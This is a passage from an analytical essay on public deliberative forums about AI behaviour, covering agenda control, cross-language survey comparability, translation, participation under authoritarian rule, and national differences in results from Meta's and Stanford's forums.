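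Some of the 2025 reviewers also appeared as experts. The Collective Intelligence Project, one of the reviewers, also advised the group of companies that Stanford had convened and ran a round of its own dialogues in partnership with the forum. Its judgment may have been sound, but a reviewer with no other part in the event would be more convincing. A committee that checks a briefing for balance and accuracy may also do nothing about subjects the briefing omits. The forum's purpose was to gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering," in the words of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. A committee would be a stronger safeguard if it could add a proposal that the sponsors did not want.

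An open call for questions is better at finding what the organizers missed, but organized groups respond most readily, as they did when the UN asked for written input. Someone also has to choose among the submissions. Landemore's plan to consult people through the most popular chatbots would reach far more people, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. But letting AI models draft the text would give whoever runs those models much of the control that survey writers have today.

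Participants can also write their own statements, as they do in collective dialogues. A participant who is asked how a companion app should behave can reply that nobody should sell one. But the organizers still write the prompt, and a reply that ignores it may win few votes. Van Liemt's team used a simpler version of this safeguard, asking people what culture meant to them before showing them any categories. A deliberative poll could easily open its first survey with a similar question.

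A deliberative poll can't change its proposals between the two surveys, so the public can only help write them before the first one. The citizens' track that Davies and others propose would link local deliberation to global meetings, and a company forum could borrow the idea. Groups in Lima, Lagos and Jakarta might each draft five proposals on romantic chatbots, and participants in every country would then rate all fifteen. This would take months and cost more, and the local groups might not be typical of their cities. But it would be the most direct way to find out whether people outside the West would frame the issue differently.

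No study appears to have measured how much the results of a public deliberation on AI change when participants set the agenda. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, describe the purpose, remit and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, but the projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the agenda. A company could measure this effect by randomly dividing the people it recruits into two groups. One group would discuss and rate the company's proposals, while the other would work from a list written by members of the public. Both groups would also answer a few identical questions to show whether the agenda had changed their views.

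## Whether answers in different languages can be compared

If a forum finds that 60 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another want AI agents to act without asking first, the two publics may differ in what they want, but it is also possible that the translation changed the question, that people had different products in mind, or that one public is more inclined to agree with any statement. A question has *measurement equivalence* when it means the same in each language and culture and people use its answer scale in the same way. Without measurement equivalence, a developer could adapt a product to a national difference that the questionnaire produced.

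### Words and experience

No organizer of an AI forum appears to have published a test of how participants who spoke different languages understood "agent," "privacy" or "fairness." Dictionary meanings show where translators could have difficulty.

| English word | Possible translation | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Turkish *ajan* | A spy |
| Agent | Arabic *wakīl* | A person with legal authority to act for another |
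| Privacy | Hindi *gopnīyatā* | Secrecy |
| Fairness | Spanish *justicia* | Justice, including the courts |

Turkey took part in the 2024 forum on AI agents, and people there might well dislike the idea of an AI *ajan* that acts on its own initiative, since the word can also mean "spy." A translator could replace the noun with Chang and colleagues' description of an agent as AI that responds to prompts by "performing actions for you, or on your behalf." The description would have to appear in the first survey as well as the briefing, because otherwise some of the change in opinion would come from people learning what the word meant.

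The evidence is better for the word "culture." When van Liemt and colleagues asked people in 13 countries what it meant, Europeans tended to mention music, literature and history, while Asians more often mentioned ancestors and the nation. At the 2025 industry-wide forum, both Indians and Americans wanted culturally tailored agents, but they may have wanted quite different things. A poor match between languages can therefore hide a disagreement as well as create one.

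Experience with AI also varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States and 17.8 percent worldwide. Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* puts the figure for Cambodia at 5.1 percent. When asked whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, many people in Dubai can draw on recent conversations of their own, while most Cambodians would have to imagine one.

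### Agreeing and extreme scores

Some people agree with almost any statement a survey puts to them. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the size of this effect at around 10 percent, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). If *s* is real support for a proposal and *h* is the share of people who agree out of habit, then

measured agreement = h + (1 − h) × s

In this invented example, half of the people in each country really favor romantic chatbots, and a fifth of those in Country B agree with everything.

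| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Real support | 50% | 50% |
| People who agree out of habit | 0% | 20% |
| Agree that companies should offer romantic chatbots | 50% | 60% |
| Agree that companies should not offer them | 50% | 60% |

A survey that used only the first statement would show a ten-point gap between two publics with identical views. Asking about both statements reveals the problem, since the two results for Country B add up to 120 percent. The extra 20 points come from people who agreed with both. Removing them leaves 40 supporters out of 80 people, or 50 percent. In practice the calculation is less exact, because a person who is torn might also agree with both statements. Using both statements also doubles the number of questions.

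Differences in how readily people agree with survey statements could affect a well-known international result. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "Products and services using AI make me excited," and Nation Thailand reports more excitement in countries with younger populations. If people in those countries also agree more readily with statements in general, the question's wording accounts for part of the pattern.

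Choosing extreme scores distorts averages in a different way. Suppose 60 percent of people in each of two countries support a proposal. In one, supporters give it 10 out of 10 and opponents give it 0, for an average of 6.0. In the other, supporters give it 7 and opponents give it 3, for an average of 5.4. If a tenth of each population then switched from opposing the proposal to supporting it, the first average would rise by 1 point and the second by only 0.4. Reporting the share of people who score above the midpoint avoids this problem but discards information about how strongly people feel.

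The same habit can mislead a company that compares its model's answers with a survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) shows that a model answering at random will, on average, match people who give extreme answers less closely than people who stay near the middle. The company could conclude that its model fits one country's values better than another's when the two countries differ only in how people use the scale.

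Researchers can partly correct for such habits. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), each participant gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated each person's average rating and how often the person chose 1 or 5. They subtracted the person's average from each rating and divided the result by the spread of that person's ratings. The corrected scores show which items a person rates relatively high, but they erase real differences in overall level. If Nigerians wanted stricter rules than Germans on every subject, the corrected scores would not show it.

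Comparing answers within one country is safer than comparing them across countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot and rated how human it seemed, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The same gap would appear if people in the first group tended to choose higher numbers regardless of the question.

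Their second experiment avoided much of the problem by randomly assigning people in the same country to versions that differed in how humanlike they were. The most humanlike version clearly raised ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Surveying the same people before and after a forum has a similar advantage, because an answering habit that stays constant cancels out when the two surveys are compared.

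### How Gallup wrote questions for 140 countries

Gallup's 2026 World Poll covers awareness of AI, use of it and attitudes toward it in more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Local interviewers went through the draft questions with each person and explored how they understood and answered them.

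People generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, often leaving out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT." Gallup tried defining AI as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused more people than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. The questionnaires therefore differ slightly between countries to keep the meaning more consistent. That seems a good tradeoff, though naming a product that was recently in a scandal could affect a country's answers.

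The draft also included a question about whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. Participants resisted the choice, and an Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried." Gallup replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry. These allow for mixed feelings, but give people who habitually say yes more chances to do so. Someone who reports being both happy and worried might be ambivalent or might be agreeing with everything, and researchers cannot tell which from those two answers alone.

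People who have never heard of AI skip the questions on use and attitudes. This keeps them from inventing an opinion, but it makes countries harder to compare. If 95 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another had heard of AI, the second country's results would describe only half its people, probably the better educated half. Gallup should publish the awareness figure next to every result on attitudes.

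Trial interviews are good at finding misunderstandings but cannot rule them out elsewhere. Gallup held an average of 12 interviews in each of four countries, which may reveal little about how an Egyptian or a Cambodian will read the same question. Lau and Nugroho call the 2026 poll the first real test and plan to check whether the definition works equally well in different places. They found that many people who had heard of AI but did not use it could give thoughtful answers, which is encouraging for forums that want to include non-users.

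### Translation, vignettes and statistical tests

Careful English wording is of little use if the translation is poor. In the European Social Survey, a long-running academic study, two translators usually work independently on each language version, then resolve their differences with a reviewer. A second translator might catch errors the first one missed. Jigsaw's *Language Policy*, written for research in poorer countries, recommends having automatic translations proofread, ideally by a first-language speaker.

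The Collective Intelligence Project combines automatic translation with human adaptation for its Global Dialogues. Banks describes a 20-person pilot before the first round, mainly to check timing, the flow of questions and the technology. If the participants were spread evenly over the seven languages, there would be fewer than three per language. A schedule of one to two weeks per round leaves little time for anything more thorough.

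Even the best translation of a word is inexact when the other language has no equivalent. Organizers could measure how much the remaining difference in meaning affects answers by randomly assigning bilingual Indians to answer in Hindi or English. Any large difference between the two groups' answers would come from the language, since both groups would be drawn from the same population. Bilingual people tend to have more education than their neighbors, so the result might not apply to everyone.

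*Anchoring vignettes* deal with differences in how people use a scale. Everyone rates their own situation and the same short description of a fictional case. Suppose one woman rates her control over her chatbot at 7 and a fictional user's control at 8, while another rates her own control at 5 and the same fictional user's at 3. The first woman gives herself a higher score than the second does, but only the second thinks she has more control than the fictional user.

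The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the technique in 2004. In their study, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the vignettes. The method assumes that everyone understands the vignettes the same way and judges themselves by the standard they apply to the fictional people. It also takes time, and it suits ratings of trust or control better than a question about whether companies should offer romantic chatbots.

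Statistical tests of equivalence look for problems after the survey. They treat each answer as

answer = baseline + weight × attitude + error

The test first checks whether the questions group together in the same way in every country, then whether their weights match. *Full equivalence* also requires matching baselines, so that people with the same attitude give the same answer on average wherever they live. Researchers can safely compare national averages only if all three match.

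Some findings do not depend on comparing averages between countries. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This finding rests on comparisons between the six uses within each country, so a national habit of giving high or low scores would not explain it.

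Comparisons may not change much when questions fail the equivalence test. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to 12 questions about trust in scientists. The questions failed the test for full equivalence, and Yang and Ma could satisfactorily adjust only six of them. In the ranking based on those six, 62 of the 68 places changed position from the original ranking, and the median change was three positions. Most of the change came from dropping the other six questions. When Yang and Ma compared rankings based on the same six questions with and without the adjustment, 36 places changed position, and the median change was one.

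Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such failures. Yang and Ma cite Christian Welzel and colleagues, who consider the problem overstated, and Bart Meuleman and colleagues, who reply that it can distort rankings in ways that look like real differences. For a developer, the size of the gap between two countries matters most. The questionnaire could easily produce a gap of a few points, but a 40-point gap on a plainly worded proposal is much harder to explain that way.

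Many AI forums cannot run the full test because it needs several questions about the same attitude, and many of their proposals stand alone. Even passing the test would not show that answers are comparable, because an answering habit that raises every answer by the same amount looks exactly like a real difference in attitude. Stable results do not show it either. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes toward AI in 24 national samples, reports that leaving out the measures with too few answers in some countries hardly changed the results, but that this check does not establish equivalence across languages.

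### The languages on offer

People also have to be able to take part in a language they speak well. The exercises differ widely in what they offer.

| Exercise | Countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2022 forum | 32 | 23 |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 4 | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English |
| Meta's 2024 forum | 5 | English, Hindi, Turkish, Arabic |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 2 | Not given in the announcements |
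| Global Dialogues | About 70 | Seven |
| UNDP's 2025 survey | 21 | 36 |
| Survey by van Liemt and colleagues | 13 | Ten, with English only in India and Nigeria |

Indians at the 2024 forum presumably deliberated in Hindi or English. India's 2011 census, the latest with language results, implies that at least three in ten Indians spoke neither Hindi nor English, even as a second or third language. Many of them live in the south and east, so the forum probably underrepresented whole regions.

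Nigerians and South Africans almost certainly had to use English. In the 2022 census, fewer than one in ten South Africans spoke English most often at home, although many more know it as a second language. Nigerians learn English mainly at school, so requiring it excludes people with little schooling, particularly in the Hausa-speaking north. Jigsaw's *Developing a language policy for research in LMICs* reports that some of the people it works with in poorer countries speak little or no English.

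Even people who qualify may be at a disadvantage. A South African whose first language is Zulu can probably answer a survey in English, but making an argument to strangers in 45 seconds is harder. Organizers could at least ask participants how well they speak the language of the event, as Jigsaw recommends, and check whether less fluent people spoke less or answered differently.

In 2026 the city of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg held a citizens' assembly with 40 members and no single working language. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026) report in *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* that the organizers first put speakers of different languages in the same small groups, where facilitators and members translated. Constant interpretation slowed the conversation and some members hesitated to speak, so the organizers grouped people by language after the first session.

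### Machine translation and summaries

In a Global Dialogue, software translates the answers that participants vote on. According to Remesh's *Multi-Language Conversations*, an organizer can offer up to ten languages, and each participant has to choose one.

A good argument will probably win fewer votes if it reads clumsily in translation. Konya and colleagues describe how Remesh also uses language models to group similar answers, label their topics and write summaries. One mistranslation can therefore affect how much agreement an answer gets, which topic it counts toward and the summary a developer reads.

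*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports that language models remained much less capable and less safe in many languages outside a small dominant group. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric AI*, cite inaccurate medical advice in Hindi and a wrongful arrest after a mistranslation from Arabic. These are examples of serious errors, but they don't show how common errors are, and models have improved a lot since. No published study appears to measure how often machine translation or summaries distort what participants in an AI dialogue wrote.

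The seven languages of the Global Dialogues are probably widely spoken ones that machines translate fairly well. If so, the main problem for someone who speaks only Hausa is being unable to take part, rather than being translated badly. Adding Hausa would let more people take part but would also make translation errors more likely.

Checking the software's work is difficult. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues translated their participants' written answers with Google Translate, then had an AI model sort them by theme. They tested the themes against human judgments, but the human judges also read the English translations, so the test could not detect what was lost in translation. Van Liemt and colleagues had members of their team review the automatic translations first.

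Remesh lets organizers export the original answers. For each language, a fluent speaker could compare 200 of them with their translations and count how many translations changed the meaning. Publishing these counts would take little work and would show readers which results to treat with caution.

In Esch, a phone on each table recorded the discussion, and software transcribed and summarized it. Participants and facilitators then corrected the software's errors before sharing the summary with the other groups. They could confirm that the summary was accurate in their own language, but someone else had to judge the translation. Esch's facilitators included native speakers of seven languages, but few organizers of a worldwide dialogue could provide native speakers for every group.

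## Whether people under authoritarian rule can take part freely

Even when a question is well translated, people who are afraid to answer truthfully can give false answers. About one person in six lives in China, and many more live under other governments that punish dissent. If organizers leave these countries out, their people have no part in deciding how AI should behave, but organizers who include them may record only what is safe to say.

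Most norms for AI behavior have little to do with who governs a country, which is a good reason to include people living under authoritarian rule. A Saudi teenager can become attached to a chatbot as easily as a Spanish one, and Saudi parents may raise concerns that Spanish parents might not. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta used its 2024 forum to extend public input to the Global South. Without Saudi Arabia, the forum would have included no Arab country. Excluding Saudis would also penalize them for a government they did not choose.

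Authoritarian governments do not always object to public deliberation. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that it has gained footholds in such countries under the less threatening name "deliberative governance." One of the best-documented examples is in China.

### The polls in Zeguo

In 2005, Zeguo, a township in eastern China, had about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. Its officials had a list of 30 possible public works, such as roads, parks and sewage plants, that would have cost 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only about 40 million. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how the township's leaders promised to fund the projects that a deliberative poll rated highest.

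The organizers drew 275 people at random from the household register and paid participants about $6 each. On April 9, 257 people came, and 235 of them completed the final survey. The participants spent the day in 16 groups led by local high-school teachers, and rated the projects from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before and after.

Average ratings changed significantly for 12 projects, whereas chance alone would explain about three such changes. One sewage plant rose from 7.5 to 9.1, while the second stage of a park meant to improve the city's image fell from 5.2 to 3.5. The township built the 12 top-rated projects and none of the others.

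Jiang Zhaohua, the township's party secretary, had not expected the high ratings for sewage treatment or the low ones for roads and showpiece projects. This is decent evidence that participants were not just guessing what officials wanted to hear. The better-off did not seem to dominate either, since average opinion moved away from the initial views of business owners and merchants on eight of ten groups of projects.

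Officials still controlled the agenda. They designed all 30 projects, and the deputy head of the city's propaganda department sat on the committee that oversaw the briefing materials. The sample was also unrepresentative. Two-thirds of participants were men because households could choose who answered, though later polls corrected this imbalance. The register also probably left out most of the migrants.

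Fishkin and colleagues, who helped prepare the questionnaires, acknowledge that authoritarian habits made the poll easier to run. People expected to take part in public projects, and party leaders had the authority to keep their promise. In Zeguo, 85 percent of the people selected took part to the end, compared with 39 percent of those invited to Meta's 2023 forum. Some people in Zeguo may have felt it would be unwise to refuse.

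Zeguo had held four of these polls by September 2008, and their subject had grown from a list of projects to the township's entire budget, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Deliberative Democracy in China* (2008).

### Discussion without shared power

*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) explains such events by separating deliberation from democracy, though the two usually go together. Deliberation means influencing people by giving them reasons, while democracy means giving people power, such as votes and rights, over decisions that affect them. In *authoritarian deliberation*, leaders let discussion influence them but keep the power to decide. They also choose what is discussed, where, and at which level of government.

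A ruling party has reasons to want public deliberation. Leaders learn what people think, people express their anger in meetings that the party controls, and officials can share the blame for unpopular decisions. Jiang described the benefit in Zeguo: "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back." A nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without consulting residents faced protests and riots.

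The range of permitted subjects can widen. In 2005 Baogang He proposed citizens' juries to examine petitions against officials, and participants at a workshop in Beijing dismissed the idea as too idealistic. At the time, officials treated petitions almost as a matter of national security. About a decade later, several local governments had set up such juries, and residents elsewhere were debating land seizures and demolitions in public forums. Over the same period, Xi Jinping's government put more pressure on dissidents and universities and forbade discussion of liberal democracy. He and Warren think local deliberation could eventually make China more democratic, but they know of no country where this has happened. In the short term, they expect local deliberation to coexist with party rule.

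A forum in China could therefore hold a genuine discussion of whether a chatbot should flirt, and participants might well change their minds. The authorities would decide whether it could also discuss what a chatbot may say about the Communist Party. A foreign company that accepted this limit would get useful answers about flirting, but the government could cite the event as proof that it listens to the public.

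### How researchers detect hidden opinions

*Preference falsification* means misstating one's view because the real one seems unsafe or unwelcome. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain why the seemingly stable Soviet Union declined so quickly. Researchers often look for it with a *list experiment*, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people think the government should be able to read conversations with chatbots. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same four statements plus the one about the government. The control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.6, so

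share who hold the view = 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5, or 50 percent

If 80 percent of people express the same view when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap is 30 points. Someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal which statements they agree with. Because someone in the treatment group who agrees with all five statements, or with none, does reveal their opinion, researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

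Two teams have recently used this method in China. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, just after China removed its limit on presidential terms. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, report two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. The table also includes an earlier result by the political scientist Wenfang Tang.

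| Opinion | Year | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 2012–13 | 92% | 88% | 4 | Tang |
| Trusts the central government | 2018 | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 | Nicholson and Huang |
| Trusts local government | 2018 | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 | Nicholson and Huang |
| Supports removing the term limit | 2018 | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 | Nicholson and Huang |
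| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 2020 | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 | Carter and colleagues |
| Thinks China's system of government is the best | 2020 | 85–89% | Just over 50% | About 35 | Carter and colleagues |

How candidly people answer depends heavily on the question. They seem fairly candid about local government and much less candid about the president's hold on power. Even so, the list experiments suggest that most people trust the central government.

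Some people also have more to fear than others. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han Chinese majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments they were about 20 points less likely to support him. A direct survey about AI surveillance might therefore get its least reliable answers from Uyghurs and others whom the state watches most closely.

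A gap between direct answers and list experiments does not prove that people are afraid, however. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found in March 2021 that 63 percent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin when asked directly, but only 40 or 44 percent did in list experiments. In the same test, support for Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had little reason to lie, fell from 56 to 34 percent. People apparently tend to undercount when a list is longer, whatever is on it. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

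Carter and colleagues report no such placebo test, so part of their gap may come from the method. They argue that the gap could also be an underestimate, since people who fear online surveillance may hide their views even in a list experiment. Nicholson and Huang's comparison of central and local government partly avoids the problem, because undercounting should have affected both equally. But each version of their list went to only about 500 people, so the eight-point difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

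List experiments need large samples because, as Blair, Coppock and Moor explain, indirect questions reduce bias but make the estimate less precise. In Frye and colleagues' 2015 surveys of about 1,600 people, the margin of error was around ten points. Meta's 2024 forum averaged 177 people per country, which would give a margin of about 30 points. A forum could instead include the experiment in its recruitment survey. YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people per country for the 2023 forum, enough for a margin of about six points.

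Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, measured how often people answered "don't know" or gave no answer to questions about their government, then subtracted the rate for harmless questions. The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. China had some of the highest scores, but most authoritarian countries scored in the normal range, which gives some reason to doubt that people in all of them routinely lie to pollsters. However, this test can't cover the harshest governments, which don't allow such surveys, and it may miss frightened people who think it safer to praise the government than to say "don't know."

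### Saudi Arabia and China in AI exercises

The 19 proposals at Meta's 2024 forum covered matters such as what an agent remembers, how it responds to emotion and whether it asks clarifying questions. Stanford CDDRL's summary mentions none on government access to data, censorship or criticism of rulers. A Saudi could probably give an opinion on most of the proposals without fear.

Some of these subjects still involve the state indirectly. An agent that remembers conversations keeps a record that the police could demand. A participant who opposed the feature for that reason could say only that privacy matters, and the organizers would not know that the concern was about the police. Proposals on personal relationships carry a different risk, because Saudi Arabia punishes same-sex relationships and sex outside marriage. A participant might rate such a proposal honestly in a questionnaire but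 avoid giving the real reason for the rating in front of strangers.

Stanford researchers have published little about the Saudi participants, but the answers they have reported do not look guarded. In a conference paper on the Saudi sample, Yadav reports that opinions shifted significantly after discussion, especially on AI agents' role in personal relationships. Support fell for letting an agent respond in a relationship without the other person knowing. Participants across the forum also preferred that the other person be informed, so Saudis seem to have responded to the arguments much as others did. These results don't show how they would have answered a question about the government.

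Stanford could apply Shen and Truex's test to the forum with very little effort. If Saudis chose "no opinion" much more often on the memory proposals than on clarifying questions, and Indians did not, the memory results would be less trustworthy.

China is missing from the forums on AI that Meta lists. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 index gives only a total of 70 countries for the Global Dialogues and does not specify whether China is one of them. Any participants in China presumably came through Prolific's panel. The project should publish the number of participants from each country with every round.

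A Google team, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, planned to include China in their study of humanlike chatbots, but the connection to OpenAI's GPT-4o was blocked there. They could have used a Chinese model instead, but then any difference between China and the other countries might have come from the model. They did include Egypt, another authoritarian country, and had the chatbot stick to everyday topics such as food.

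### Which questions are safe

The same question can be harmless in Brazil and dangerous in China. The table is a rough judgment based on the kinds of subjects Chinese authorities allow people to discuss, and the risks could change quickly.

| Question | Likely risk in China | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should an AI agent ask before it pays for something? | Low | It concerns consumers and companies |
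| May a chatbot act as a romantic partner? | Fairly low | It concerns private life, although officials may have a policy on it |
| How long should a company keep conversations? | Moderate | It leads easily to the question of who else can read them |
| Would AI make better decisions than officials? | High | It invites criticism of officials |
| Should a chatbot discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square? | High | The authorities censor the subject |

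The Global Dialogues regularly ask a version of the fourth question. A cautious person in China would probably answer "disagree" whatever they thought, so AI would seem less popular there than it is.

Leaving out dangerous questions causes a different problem. If organizers drop a question only in China, they can't compare China with other countries on that question. If they drop it everywhere, restrictions in the least free country limit what people in freer countries such as Brazil can discuss. It would be better to ask everyone a common set of safe questions, add others where people can answer them safely, and publish which questions were left out and where. This would suit Stanford's forums, in which each country deliberates separately. It is harder in a collective dialogue, where the software could ask a Saudi participant to vote on another participant's insult to the king.

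### Permits and participants' safety

In China, foreign organizations have to commission surveys from licensed local firms and need official approval for surveys on social issues. Officials can therefore remove a question before anyone answers it, and a firm may remove it first to protect its license. Even so, Carter and colleagues worked with a private market research firm to ask people whether they supported Xi or would join a protest.

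A forum exposes people more than a survey does because participants speak to about ten others, any of whom could report them. Organizers cannot guarantee that these strangers will keep what they hear confidential. Saudi courts have imposed prison sentences of more than 20 years for posts on social media.

Some plans that make the forums more accountable and useful also add to the risk, because they require someone to keep contact details, share answers or process what people say. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced calls to tell past participants what Meta did with their input, as well as a program for outside researchers to analyze the data. It is also working with Meta on AI that could identify themes in discussions as they happen.

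In authoritarian countries, organizers could let participants use false names and keep their cameras off. They could delete recordings quickly and store contact details separately from answers. Organizers should tell participants about any remaining risk before they agree to join. Local partners need protection too, because they remain in the country after the foreign researchers leave. If an honest answer could send someone to prison, organizers should not ask the question, however valuable the result would be.

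### Exiles and officials as substitutes

Organizers could instead recruit people who have left. Chinese people living in Canada, for example, can usually speak more freely than their relatives at home, though some will worry that the authorities could punish those relatives. But emigrants differ in education, wealth and often politics from the people who stayed, and they use different chatbots.

It would be hard to correct for these differences. In Carter and colleagues' list experiments, Chinese people with a college education were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the government than those who had only finished early middle school. A sample of graduates in Toronto could therefore be more critical than people in China because they left, or less critical because they are graduates. Emigrants could still help by checking a translation or pointing out arguments missing from a briefing.

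Government delegates are the other people who can speak for the public, and at the United Nations they are often the only ones. They can explain what their government will accept, which matters for any agreement between states, but they are a poor guide to what the public thinks. In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidential term limit. Nicholson and Huang began a survey the next month and found no evidence that most people supported the change. Even Jiang, who governed a single township, had misjudged what its residents wanted. If a Chinese delegate in Geneva says that the Chinese people want strict limits on romantic chatbots, a developer should record this as the government's position and treat the public's view as unknown.

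## Where national publics agreed and where they differed

By the end of the 2023 forum on chatbots, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States were on the same side of most questions. Chang and colleagues report each country's support for 34 proposals, not counting a question about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. After discussion, support for 27 of the 34 was either above 50 percent in all four countries or below 50 percent in all four. The table shows ten of the proposals, with the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest country in the last column.

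| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 5 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% | 1 |
| Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% | 10 |
| Use past conversations even if users don't know | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 13 |
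| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if users know | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 12 |
| Make them as humanlike as possible even if users don't know | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% | 9 |
| Prefer predictable answers in chatbots meant for information | 75.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 1 |
| Personalize answers using online activity | 65.0% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 33 |
| Personalize answers using online activity, with permission | 83.2% | 58.4% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 25 |
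| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created | 77.4% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 57.7% | 30 |

Even if the four publics held identical views, random samples of this size would typically put the highest and lowest countries about five points apart. The results on friendly companionship are therefore not evidence of a national difference, and it is partly luck that some gaps were as small as one point.

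Opinion on romance with AI was split in similar proportions in every country. About 37 percent of people in each supported allowing it for informed users, and between 43 and 51 percent opposed it. Separate national rules would not help a developer, because they would displease about as many people as a single worldwide rule. At least 16 percent of Brazilians supported both allowing romance for informed users and limiting AI to friendly companionship. They may have wanted a friendly default that users could switch off, which was not among the proposals.

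Opposition to making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users was clearer, at 64.2 percent in Brazil, 79.3 percent in Germany, 70.7 percent in Spain and 71.0 percent in the United States. No more than 5 percent in any country thought a chatbot never needed to disclose that it was a bot, but people disagreed about how often it should. Depending on the country, between 39 and 49 percent thought telling users once, when they register, was enough. The share who wanted later reminders, either periodically or with every answer, was 49 percent in Brazil and Spain, 47 percent in Germany and 56 percent in the United States.

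### Online activity and trusted sources

The widest gap in the forum was over using people's online activity to personalize answers. Brazilians were twice as likely as Germans to support it. Asking permission raised German support to 58.4 percent, but a quarter of Germans still opposed it.

Part of the 33-point gap between Brazil and Germany in support for personalization may come from a greater tendency among Brazilians to agree with survey statements. The forum also asked whether chatbots should prioritize standardized answers that don't rely on user data, and 61.2 percent of Brazilians supported that too. Support for the two proposals adds up to 126 percent in Brazil and 89 percent in Germany. If everyone who supported both did so out of a habit of agreeing, then without them 53 percent of Brazilians would favor personalization. Among Germans who supported one proposal or the other, the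 figure would be 36 percent, which would reduce the gap to 17 points.

That correction is probably too large, because someone could sincerely want standardized answers as the default and personal ones on request. Brazilians also did not agree more readily with everything. 68 percent of them approved of chatbots using peer-reviewed science or major press outlets as sources, compared with 84 percent of Germans. The real gap on online activity probably lies between the uncorrected and corrected figures, which still makes it one of the largest in the forum.

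Opinions also differed about whom a chatbot should rely on. Support for global authorities such as the World Health Organization was 84 percent in Germany and 83 percent in Spain, but 65 percent in the United States. Brazil gave the most support to the proposal that a chatbot draw perspectives from the country where it was created. This result is harder to interpret because, taken literally, the proposal would give Brazilians who use ChatGPT an American outlook. Some Brazilians may have imagined a Brazilian chatbot.

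### AI agents in six countries

Participants in the 2024 forum, from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, also wanted users to know what an AI system was doing and to have some control over it. According to Stanford CDDRL, they preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers, rather than have it remember by default or ask them only once. They wanted users to learn about agents before using them, and to know when an agent was responding to their emotions. They favored agents that ask clarifying questions before answering.

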